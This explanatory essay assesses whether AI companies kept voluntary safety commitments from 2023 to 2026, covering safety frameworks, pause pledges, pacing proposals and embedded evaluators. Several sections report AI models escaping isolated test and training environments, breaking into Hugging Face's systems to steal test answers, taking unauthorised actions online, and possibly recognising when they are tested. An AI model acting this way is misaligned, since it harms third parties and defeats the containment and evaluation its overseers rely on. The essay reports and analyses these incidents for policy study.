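Seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to eight voluntary commitments with the White House in July 2023. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to:

- attack their own models to find dangers, and have outsiders do the same (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with governments and each other;
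- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fail;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to society's greatest challenges.

The commitments were to last until regulation covered the same issues. The first seven companies made them only for models more powerful than any available at the time, so a company could have argued that the commitments did not cover some of its later models.

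Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the wording of the commitments. A company got a point if its own published documents showed that it had met the indicator by the end of 2024. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest.

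The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came top with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Apple came last with 13.3%. The first seven signatories averaged 69%, against 44.6% for the eight that joined in September 2023. Both groups had more than 15 months to publish something, so Wang and colleagues suspected that the early signatories' business practices fitted the commitments better.

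Companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, averaging 17%. Eleven scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for catching insiders who might steal a model. Some signatories barely develop models at all, so they had little to protect. Others may have had good reasons to withhold security details that could help thieves. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each disclosed enough to earn two of the three available points.

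Companies often earned points for things they would have done anyway. All 16 reported what their models can do, which also helps them advertise. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. The average score for identifying AI-generated content was 92.2%, but half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images, and most of that half earned those points without doing anything.

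A company may have scored low only because it did not publish evidence of keeping its commitments, which the companies had mostly not promised to do. Scores can also overstate how well a company did. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, although encryption on its platforms makes abuse harder to detect. Wang and colleagues also could not tell whether the commitments had changed any company's behaviour. More fundamentally, the scores don't measure restraint. A company could have scored 100% without ever slowing down, because none of the 30 indicators required it to delay a training run.

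### The Seoul commitments

Companies made more demanding promises at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen signed them, including Zhipu in China and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates, according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. They also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds.

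The companies would set those thresholds themselves, with input from governments. According to the full text, available in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), it should also be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a company that changes its approach should publicly explain why.

Publishing a document is among the easiest safety promises to keep, and many signatories did not keep it. Four more companies joined after Seoul, but of the resulting 20, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a report by the AI evaluation non-profit METR, counts only 12 that had published a framework. Of the original 16, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu had not. Most of these are well behind the frontier, so their failure to publish is less worrying than OpenAI's would be. All the leading American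 developers did publish.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored the commitments in the 12 documents against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. Low scores are not surprising, because those industries have had decades to develop their methods. But a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of the companies could have done far better without developing new methods.

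All 12 companies scored below 25% for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept. They used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. Most hedged their commitments to pause with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and senior executives usually kept the final decision. This is hard to reconcile with the Seoul condition about thresholds, because nobody can tell whether a company broke its promise to stop at a threshold without knowing when a model has crossed it. Stelling and colleagues assessed only documents, though, and a company may be more or less careful in practice than its documents suggest.

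### How developers rewrote their frameworks

Several companies have since weakened parts of their frameworks:

| Developer | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside experts would test its safeguards | No commitment to outside testing of safeguards |
| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may" notify them |
| Google DeepMind | It would update its safety arguments through further testing | It "may" update them if it thinks this necessary |
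| Google DeepMind | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, with doubled progress as an example | The same kind of threshold, without a number |
| Anthropic | It would not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | It would delay in certain cases that depend on rivals |

Stelling and colleagues found no clear justification for some of the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind, which seems inconsistent with the Seoul promise to explain such changes. Anthropic explained its change at length.

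Some frameworks also tie a developer's safeguards to what its rivals do. The third version of Google DeepMind's framework allows the company to consider how much risk a model adds compared with competitors' models. Meta's threshold applies only if its model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so the obligation could disappear once another company released a similar model.

There is a sensible argument for such clauses. If a dangerous ability is already freely available, a company that withholds it loses business and protects hardly anyone. But if every developer reasons this way, the limit can keep rising with the competition, so it does little to restrain a race. Suppose, hypothetically, that two developers each allow themselves to release a model 10% riskier than the riskiest one already on the market. If they take turns, the tenth release could be about 2.6 times as risky as the model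 they started from, even though no release was more than 10% riskier than the one before.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer quoted the company as writing that its system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its AI outgrew its safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

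The promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund trace through its versions in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless "bad actor" being about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could lower its safeguards if any other developer was about to pass one of the same thresholds without equivalent protections, and it would then press the US government to act. This broader exception was in a footnote, and many readers took the commitment to be firmer than it was.

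On 24 February 2026 Anthropic dropped the general commitment to pause. It now separates what it will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it has moved the most demanding safeguards into the second category. The latest revision, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), contains two commitments to delay a "highly capable" model, which roughly means one that could replace its entire research staff or double the pace of AI progress:

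- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case for safety, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither commitment covers a close race against a careless rival, the danger described in the race models. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation. The second commitment resembles the cooperative strategy in an assurance game, but it requires far more trust than the earlier example. In that example, a developer could be careful if it saw a two-thirds chance that its one rival would be careful too, whereas Anthropic wants strong evidence about every competitor.

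Anthropic's main reason is that one company cannot make the industry safe alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) also said that it had struggled to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. For example, its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. It added that governments had moved more slowly than it had hoped.

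Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later took a more favourable view. They point out that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting it would trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, and it now publishes regular reports on the overall risk from its models, including some that it uses only internally. But Williams and Freund think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because doing so would have hurt its reputation more under a firm promise to pause. They had never thought a pause was likely, though. The blogger Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments, though he preferred that it do so openly rather than silently.

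Anthropic's reasoning about rivals is sound as far as it goes, and it fits Gan's finding that when one lab slows down, its rivals slow down by less. But Anthropic had rivals in 2023 too, and the difference since then was that the demanding part of its promise was getting closer. Something similar had happened on a smaller scale in May 2025. In the same month that Anthropic first activated its third level of safeguards, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic's explanation, that the relevant dangers didn't depend on such thefts, may well be right, but outsiders still have reason to be wary of a company that revises its promises when the time comes to keep them.

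### Grades from outside

The most prominent independent rating is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on extreme risks from technology. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public evidence up to 3 June 2026 and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

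| Company | White House score, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 77% (Google) | C | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | Did not sign | D- | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | D- | D- | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | D | F |
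| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F | F |

No company earned better than a D+ for "existential safety", which covers a company's plans for keeping control of very advanced AI. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, and said this had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the findings as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

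These grades measure a company's safety practices in general, so they are only partly a record of kept promises. They also do not certify how safely any model performs, as eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) noted. The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so readers cannot see how far the experts disagreed. The institute also has strong views of its own. Its indicators include whether a company answered its questionnaire and whether the company endorsed an October 2025 statement against the race to superintelligence. A careful company could lose marks on both. The ranking is probably more reliable than the exact grades, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also took the top three places in the White House study, which used a different method.

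### Promises that developers kept

Anthropic clearly kept its promise on its third level of safeguards. It had said that models able to help make biological or chemical weapons would need stronger protections, and in May 2025 it put them in place without waiting for its rivals. The protections included software that screens what users ask and what the model answers. Within months of Anthropic adopting its framework, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar ones, which is some evidence for Amodei's race to the top. Williams and Freund fear that other companies could also follow Anthropic in weakening their commitments, using its revision as an excuse.

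Anthropic also lost a Pentagon contract over a limit it set, as the Future of Life Institute recounts. The Pentagon demanded unrestricted use of the company's model, and Anthropic refused because of concerns about autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The refusal is good evidence that the company will sometimes put a principle above revenue. But the limits turned out to be narrow. After reports linked Anthropic's AI to a military strike that killed around 120 children, Amodei conceded that he did not know how the armed forces had used it. He maintained that the use would not have crossed the company's red lines, because a person made the final decision.

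In spring 2026 Anthropic also kept its Mythos model, which had found thousands of unknown software flaws, from general release. It put a successor with stronger safeguards on public sale in June. Holding back a product costs money, but the developer can still use the model in its own research and keep training the next one. Losing a defence contract doesn't slow research much either. These examples show a willingness to give up sales, but they don't show whether a developer would accept falling behind its competitors.

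### Whether cheap promises predict expensive ones

OpenAI had the highest score in the White House study but, by Fortune's account, failed to deliver the computing power it had promised. A company can therefore do well on the study's 30 modest indicators and still break a large promise. Similarly, Anthropic kept its commitment to a third level of safeguards, which it wrote that it could introduce alone "at reasonable costs". It rewrote its commitments to the stronger safeguards planned for later, which it said might be impossible without collective action.

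A good record on easy promises should reassure people only a little. Suppose half of all developers are committed, meaning that they would accept a large loss for the sake of safety. Suppose also that committed developers keep 95% of their easy promises and the others keep 80%, since keeping them is good publicity. If a developer keeps an easy promise, the chance that it is committed rises from 50% to only 54%. If it breaks one, the chance falls to 20%. Now suppose committed developers keep 60% of hard promises and the others keep 5%. A developer that keeps a hard promise is then 92% likely to be committed.

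These percentages are invented, and a long run of kept promises would count for more than a single one, but they illustrate how to interpret the record. The signatories that never published a framework gave outsiders a good reason to doubt them, because the promise was very easy to keep. The companies that published one learned to write safety frameworks, hired people to run them and gave critics something to hold them to. Those steps are useful, but they are much weaker evidence of whether a company would stop a training run while a rival caught up.

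Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms and OpenAI's computing pledge deserve more weight because they were expensive. The most expensive promise, to pause alone, was never publicly tested. Anthropic wrote in its revised policy that the situation it feared, in which a careful developer pauses while careless ones carry on, had not yet arisen.

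## What came of the developers' 2026 calls to slow down?

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped part of its training, which came close to testing the promise to pause alone. Before and after that pause, the heads of the leading companies repeatedly said that AI should advance more slowly, but most of their statements contained no commitments.

### The requests of June and July

The two company statements of June left the next step to others. Anthropic offered to slow down if others verifiably did the same, but nobody had a reliable way to verify a slowdown, so no rival could have met that condition, however sincere the offer was. Altman and Pachocki's call for an international organisation depended on governments.

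On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, named Amodei, Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, among the signatories. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", so they wanted Washington's help. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support, and did not want a pause.

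The list of signatories was broad partly because signing required little. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* describes the personal comments that some signatories added. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to panicking in a crisis. John Schulman, chief scientist at the start-up Thinking Machines, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms themselves before the government stepped in. They signed as employees, so their signatures did not commit their companies to anything.

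### Why the mood changed

The statement followed a serious security failure at OpenAI. During an internal test of hacking ability, two of its models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger research prototype, broke out of an isolated test environment and reached the internet through a previously unknown software flaw. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the test answers and steal them. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, according to Nolan.

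Anthropic disclosed three similar intrusions from its own tests in July. In early August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that new models from both companies had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during a routine evaluation. Amodei argued that every frontier developer should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He thought the agents did little damage that time because they were not yet very capable.

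By early September, senior researchers were criticising the race in public. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Pachocki's view that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported his colleague Jacob Coxon's resignation statement, put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Neither man had an obvious commercial reason to say this about his own employer.

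### What OpenAI paused

The highest danger level in OpenAI's safety framework is "critical", at which the company had pledged to pause development until it had better controls. A model reaches this level in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a broad goal.

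On 7 August, OpenAI told Axios that it "cannot rule out" that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the critical level. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development and pause internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. To its credit, OpenAI acted on a suspicion without waiting for proof. Many companies' frameworks are vague enough that they would have allowed it to continue as planned.

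OpenAI announced a wider slowdown on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, citing both Astra and the Hugging Face incident. For two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, on the newest models it planned to release. Hürriyet Daily News reported in *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks* that the company's largest planned run of this kind was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued. The Chinese news agency 财联社 reasoned in *OpenAI又宣布“暂缓前沿模型训练”？* (2026) that the two weeks must have started around the time of the Astra announcement. The public therefore learned of the two-week pause as it was ending, and some of the work had already resumed.

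The new safeguards may delay OpenAI more than its two-week pause did, though a lasting slowdown is easier to overlook. *急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that monitoring takes about 20% of the computing power used by the activity it monitors. If OpenAI has a fixed number of chips, a cluster that used to do 100 units of this work now does about 83, with the rest of its capacity going to monitoring. A job that took ten months would take twelve. This applies only to the monitored part of training, and OpenAI can make up the difference by buying more chips.

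The pause had little visible effect on sales. Altman said that he still expected to release new models soon and that the delay would affect later ones. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after it had first slowed the model's development. Demand was so high that OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). On 8 September, OpenAI revealed that an unreleased model, more powerful than Astra, had solved one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics.

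Some people doubted the stated reason for the pause. 刘 reported that internet users asked what evidence they would ever see that OpenAI had met its own security standards. Others suspected that the pause was marketing, or an excuse for a training run that was going badly. OpenAI's finances are consistent with either a sincere pause or an excuse. Its operating loss had grown from $9.3 billion in the first quarter to $12.3 billion in the second, and investors were disappointed that it was growing more slowly than Anthropic. OpenAI therefore had a lot to lose by pausing, but it also had a motive to find a respectable explanation for delays.

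OpenAI probably did slow down for safety reasons. The break-in was real, an outside company had discovered it, and OpenAI's framework called for a pause. But OpenAI was repairing its own security, which it needed to do anyway. Reuters' *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack* (2026) described the slowdown as lasting while the company overhauled its research and training systems. Waiting for alignment research to catch up would take much longer, with no obvious end point.

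The overhaul did not prevent another escape. On 20 September an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment through a gap in the filter meant to stop it looking up outside internet addresses. OpenAI again paused training of its most powerful models, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), which also reported that a kill switch had failed. The second pause is further evidence that OpenAI will stop work after a frightening incident, but weaker evidence that it can stop before one happens.

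OpenAI's pauses also did not meet the condition in Anthropic's June offer, because they involved only one company and outsiders had no established way to confirm them. The US government had meanwhile interrupted sales for longer. Nolan reported that Anthropic had suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and that officials had forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

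### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that calls for a pause had made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of stronger ones. He compared studying alignment on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a great deal from current models, so extra time would now be useful. This reasonably explains why he didn't want to slow down earlier, but the same reasoning would also let a developer postpone slowing down until its models were already dangerous.

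He proposed three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it follows its safety practices and commitments.
2. Frontier developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress", with government help where the law makes this difficult.
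3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself unconditionally only to the first step, letting outside evaluators watch, and asked governments to require the same of its competitors. An evaluator can report that a company is moving too fast, but does not slow it down. Anthropic's promise to go slower still depended on others.

ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) summarised the several levels of international agreement that Amodei described for the third step. He thought the most achievable was a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder for the US and its adversaries to agree to test models before release, and harder still to agree on a "speed limit" for AI that improves itself. He compared that limit to Cold War treaties that capped missile numbers but left each side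 enough to deter the other. The comparison is imperfect, because a country with half as many missiles can still deter an attack, whereas coming second in developing self-improving AI might be worth very little. Amodei replies that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage.

Three competitors endorsed the essay within nine hours of its publication:

| | What he said on 12 September | What he promised |
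|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | "Dario is right" | Nothing specific |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | He agreed "that we need to pace the frontier" | OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The direction was correct, but the details needed work | Nothing specific |

Musk's support was the most surprising because, as Berkowitz noted, he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls to slow down. It was also the least informative, because agreeing with a competitor's essay requires no sacrifice, especially from a company that is behind and would gain if the leaders slowed.

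Besides making the promise on evaluators, Altman told Fortune in an interview released that day that OpenAI would not go public in 2026. He said it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Postponing a listing can be expensive for a company that needs so much money. But OpenAI's losses were growing, so it may also have held off because it expected a poor reception from investors.

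By November, Anthropic had begun to keep its one unilateral promise from the September plan by starting work with embedded evaluators. In his sequel, Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. He added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That commitment would not require Anthropic to stop if it thought safe AI was possible but saw that it was not currently building AI safely.

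### Talks between the companies

The day before Amodei's essay appeared, Bloomberg reported that Altman had told OpenAI's staff about a possible voluntary pause coordinated with other developers. According to Siddiqui's account of the report, agreement might be difficult. A pause would be stricter than the pacing that Altman and his rivals endorsed a day later.

An agreement of this kind may be illegal in the United States. Antitrust law generally prohibits competitors from agreeing to limit what they produce, and a joint decision to delay better products could look like cartel behavior. Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination would therefore need government support. Altman said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. These positions are compatible, because a company can admit evaluators, improve its security or delay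 its own model on its own, but it may need legal protection to agree with its rivals to limit the pace of development.

In October, Altman took employees through three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. The newsletter predicted that OpenAI would find pacing difficult, and getting every frontier developer to agree on a method much harder.

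The companies have to agree on what to limit before they can agree on how much. A cap on computing power would favour a company with efficient methods. A cap on what models can do would stop the leader first and let the others catch up. A cap on how much research AI performs would most restrict the company that had automated the most. So each company can sincerely support pacing and still prefer the cap that hurts its rivals more.

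### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was easier for the companies to sign than an agreement to slow down. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. It has four layers: a company's own controls on its frontier models, internal monitoring, independent audits, and oversight by the board of directors.

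The layers are meant to back each other up. If engineers forget to isolate a model during a test, the internal monitors should notice. If the monitors miss it, an auditor may find the mistake later, and the board can make the executives fix it. This is sensible and might have helped with the summer's incidents. But most of the people in these layers work for the company or are responsible for its commercial success. If the board agrees with the executives that a risk is worth taking, nobody in the four layers can overrule them.

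The Accord also sets no deadlines or penalties. A company that signed in September and had arranged no audit a year later could say it was still preparing one. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reported that the Accord had been described as "morally binding", which means it is voluntary, and that federal legislation might follow.

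The Accord sets no pace either. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." This was consistent with the administration's position, as Bessent had said three weeks earlier that "We can't pause", because China would not. Amodei wrote more favourably in November that the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. It did adopt part of the first step in his plan, but it left out the limits on speed, which were the plan's purpose.

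### More models and a proposed limit

The companies kept releasing stronger models. Meta introduced Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on 12 October, 13 days after the Accord. In November, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, about ten weeks after the original Astra. The testing company Artificial Analysis ranked Fable 5.2 first and the new Astra second in its November comparison, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

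These releases do not prove that the companies broke their word, because a developer can pace itself without halting. It could release a model every two months and still be going more slowly than it might have. But none of the companies had said how fast it would otherwise have gone, or by how much it would slow down. Without those figures, neither outsiders nor the companies can show whether the companies paced themselves.

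On 30 November Altman and Brockman came closer to proposing a specific number. They wanted the leading developers to agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, as The Next Web reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

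Altman and Brockman's proposal goes further than the September endorsements because it ties permission to continue to evidence of safety. It also resembles the if-then structure of the companies' own safety frameworks, except that a company could not loosen the limit alone. But it was only a proposal, and nobody had yet agreed to it. Going by the November ranking, a limit on capability would also affect Anthropic before OpenAI, although the ranking leaves out both companies' unreleased models.

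Anthropic responded within a week. On 4 December its co-founder Jared Kaplan published the company's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). Six months after Anthropic's conditional offer, two rivals were discussing a common limit in public and exchanging data. That was progress, but they could disagree over the measure for a long time, and neither had promised to wait until they agreed.

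### Regulatory capture and self-interest

Sacks had suggested in September that the calls for pacing were a bid for regulatory capture or an election-season trick. The second suggestion now looks implausible, because Altman and Brockman made their proposal four weeks after the midterm elections, too late to influence the vote.

Regulatory capture is more plausible, at least for some of the rules. If evaluators and audits cost a developer $50 million a year, Anthropic could easily pay, but a start-up with revenue of $20 million could not. Exempting companies below the frontier, as Hassabis proposed, would mostly solve this problem. A limit on capability, though, would be a strange choice for a dominant company, because it holds back the leader and lets competitors catch up.

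The leading companies could still gain from a limit that applied to all of them, because each could spend less on training without fear that another would overtake it. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the industry's request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and offered another way to structure safety talks until Washington provides real leadership. Their suspicion is natural, since a cartel would ask for the same exemption. But in Gan's model, the pace that is best for the companies as a group is also far safer than a race. A selfish motive therefore does not make an agreement bad, though it does give the public a reason to want someone other than the companies to decide the terms.

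Karpf accused Anthropic more broadly of self-interest, noting that it was winning the race and boasting of a $30 trillion market while warning about the danger. In a shorter version of his argument, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he objected to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and the supervisors who work inside banks. Bank supervisors have an effect, he wrote, because the government can impose serious penalties, and an evaluator invited in by a company has no such power.

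Amodei answers that Anthropic has long argued for regulation, even when accused of hype or regulatory capture, and that he wants governments to require every frontier developer to have embedded evaluators. This partly meets Karpf's objection, since a legal requirement could carry penalties. Anthropic would benefit from a law that makes competitors copy what it already does, but so would anyone who wants the practice to spread.

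The developers also faced the threat of something harsher. Berkowitz thought publicly putting safety first might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms it did not choose. In September, members of Congress were asking to stay in session to deal with AI, and Senator Bernie Sanders was pushing to force a pause and make the most advanced AI illegal. A company that feared such a law would have good reason to offer something milder first, and a reason to lose interest in it once the threat receded.

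Lobbying is better evidence of what the companies want than their essays are, because they pay for it and mostly do it out of public view. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said that technology companies have long said one thing in public and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. He cited OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat bills for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. OpenAI replied that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Dean Ball, its head of strategic futures, conceded to Axios that the company did not have such a policy yet. In its reply, OpenAI did not address the audits. It may have objected to how those bills were written, but a company that welcomes outside evaluators while opposing laws that require outside audits can still send the evaluators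 away.

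## Can outsiders check that a developer keeps its word?

In late November 2026, Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improving AI, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Sacks had dared the company to slow down without waiting for the government, and it apparently did. But outsiders couldn't distinguish a deliberate delay from one caused by a late delivery of chips without seeing the original schedule and the records of what the company's computers did during those six weeks.

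An outsider who wants to know whether a developer is holding back needs to find out:

- when each training run started and how much computing power it used;
- how staff and AI agents use unreleased models inside the company;
- how fast the company's best models are improving, including those it has not released;
- whether its safeguards work as well as it claims.

Anyone can test the safeguards on a released model by trying to get past them, but the developer holds nearly all the other evidence. Internal use of models is especially hard for outsiders to see. For example, Amodei has proposed that developers wait a set number of days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it for AI research. A developer could break this rule without selling or announcing anything, so outsiders could learn of it only from the developer's logs or staff.

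### Evaluators inside the company

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes Amodei calling embedded evaluators "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". Their job would include reporting incidents and examining both a company's finished models and how it trains them.

Anthropic announced the first arrangement of this kind on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The evaluators come from METR, the non-profit that counted the Seoul safety frameworks. Six of its staff have company equipment and workspace, and can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. Anthropic is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman,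 Hugging Face's policy chief, said evaluators need expertise and tests that others can repeat, as well as access (EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026)).

Boero (2026) reported in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that METR can publish its conclusions without an Anthropic veto. Anthropic can remove confidential details, but METR may then tell readers that Anthropic removed something and whether the findings depended on what was removed. This stops the company from quietly turning a bad report into a good one, but readers may have to accept a conclusion without seeing the reasons for it.

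Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors has a weakness besides the lack of penalties that Karpf pointed out. Supervisors have a legal right to be in a bank, so the bank cannot send them away. Gyges rightly argues that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it, although dismissing METR would embarrass a company that has promised the public this kind of scrutiny. METR is freer than American bank supervisors in one respect, because it can publish a damaging conclusion while they keep most of their findings confidential. Its influence comes almost entirely from publicity, so it depends on whether customers, employees and legislators care about what it publishes.

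Gyges also doubts that METR is independent. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties like these might have to give up the audit. The worry is reasonable, but few people understand frontier models well enough to assess them, and most of them know each other. METR's published reviews are better evidence than these ties of whether it goes easy on Anthropic.

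### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development. The argument relied partly on a survey of how employees used the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and it found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted the conclusion, because its own tests and the lack of any public report of the model automating a key field supported it. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed.

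Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026), which dealt with more capable models, set out eight claims about misalignment. Among them were that its models were unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have undetected severe misalignment across their behaviour. Anthropic also acknowledged that models might recognise tests more often than it believed, which would make good behaviour during tests less reassuring.

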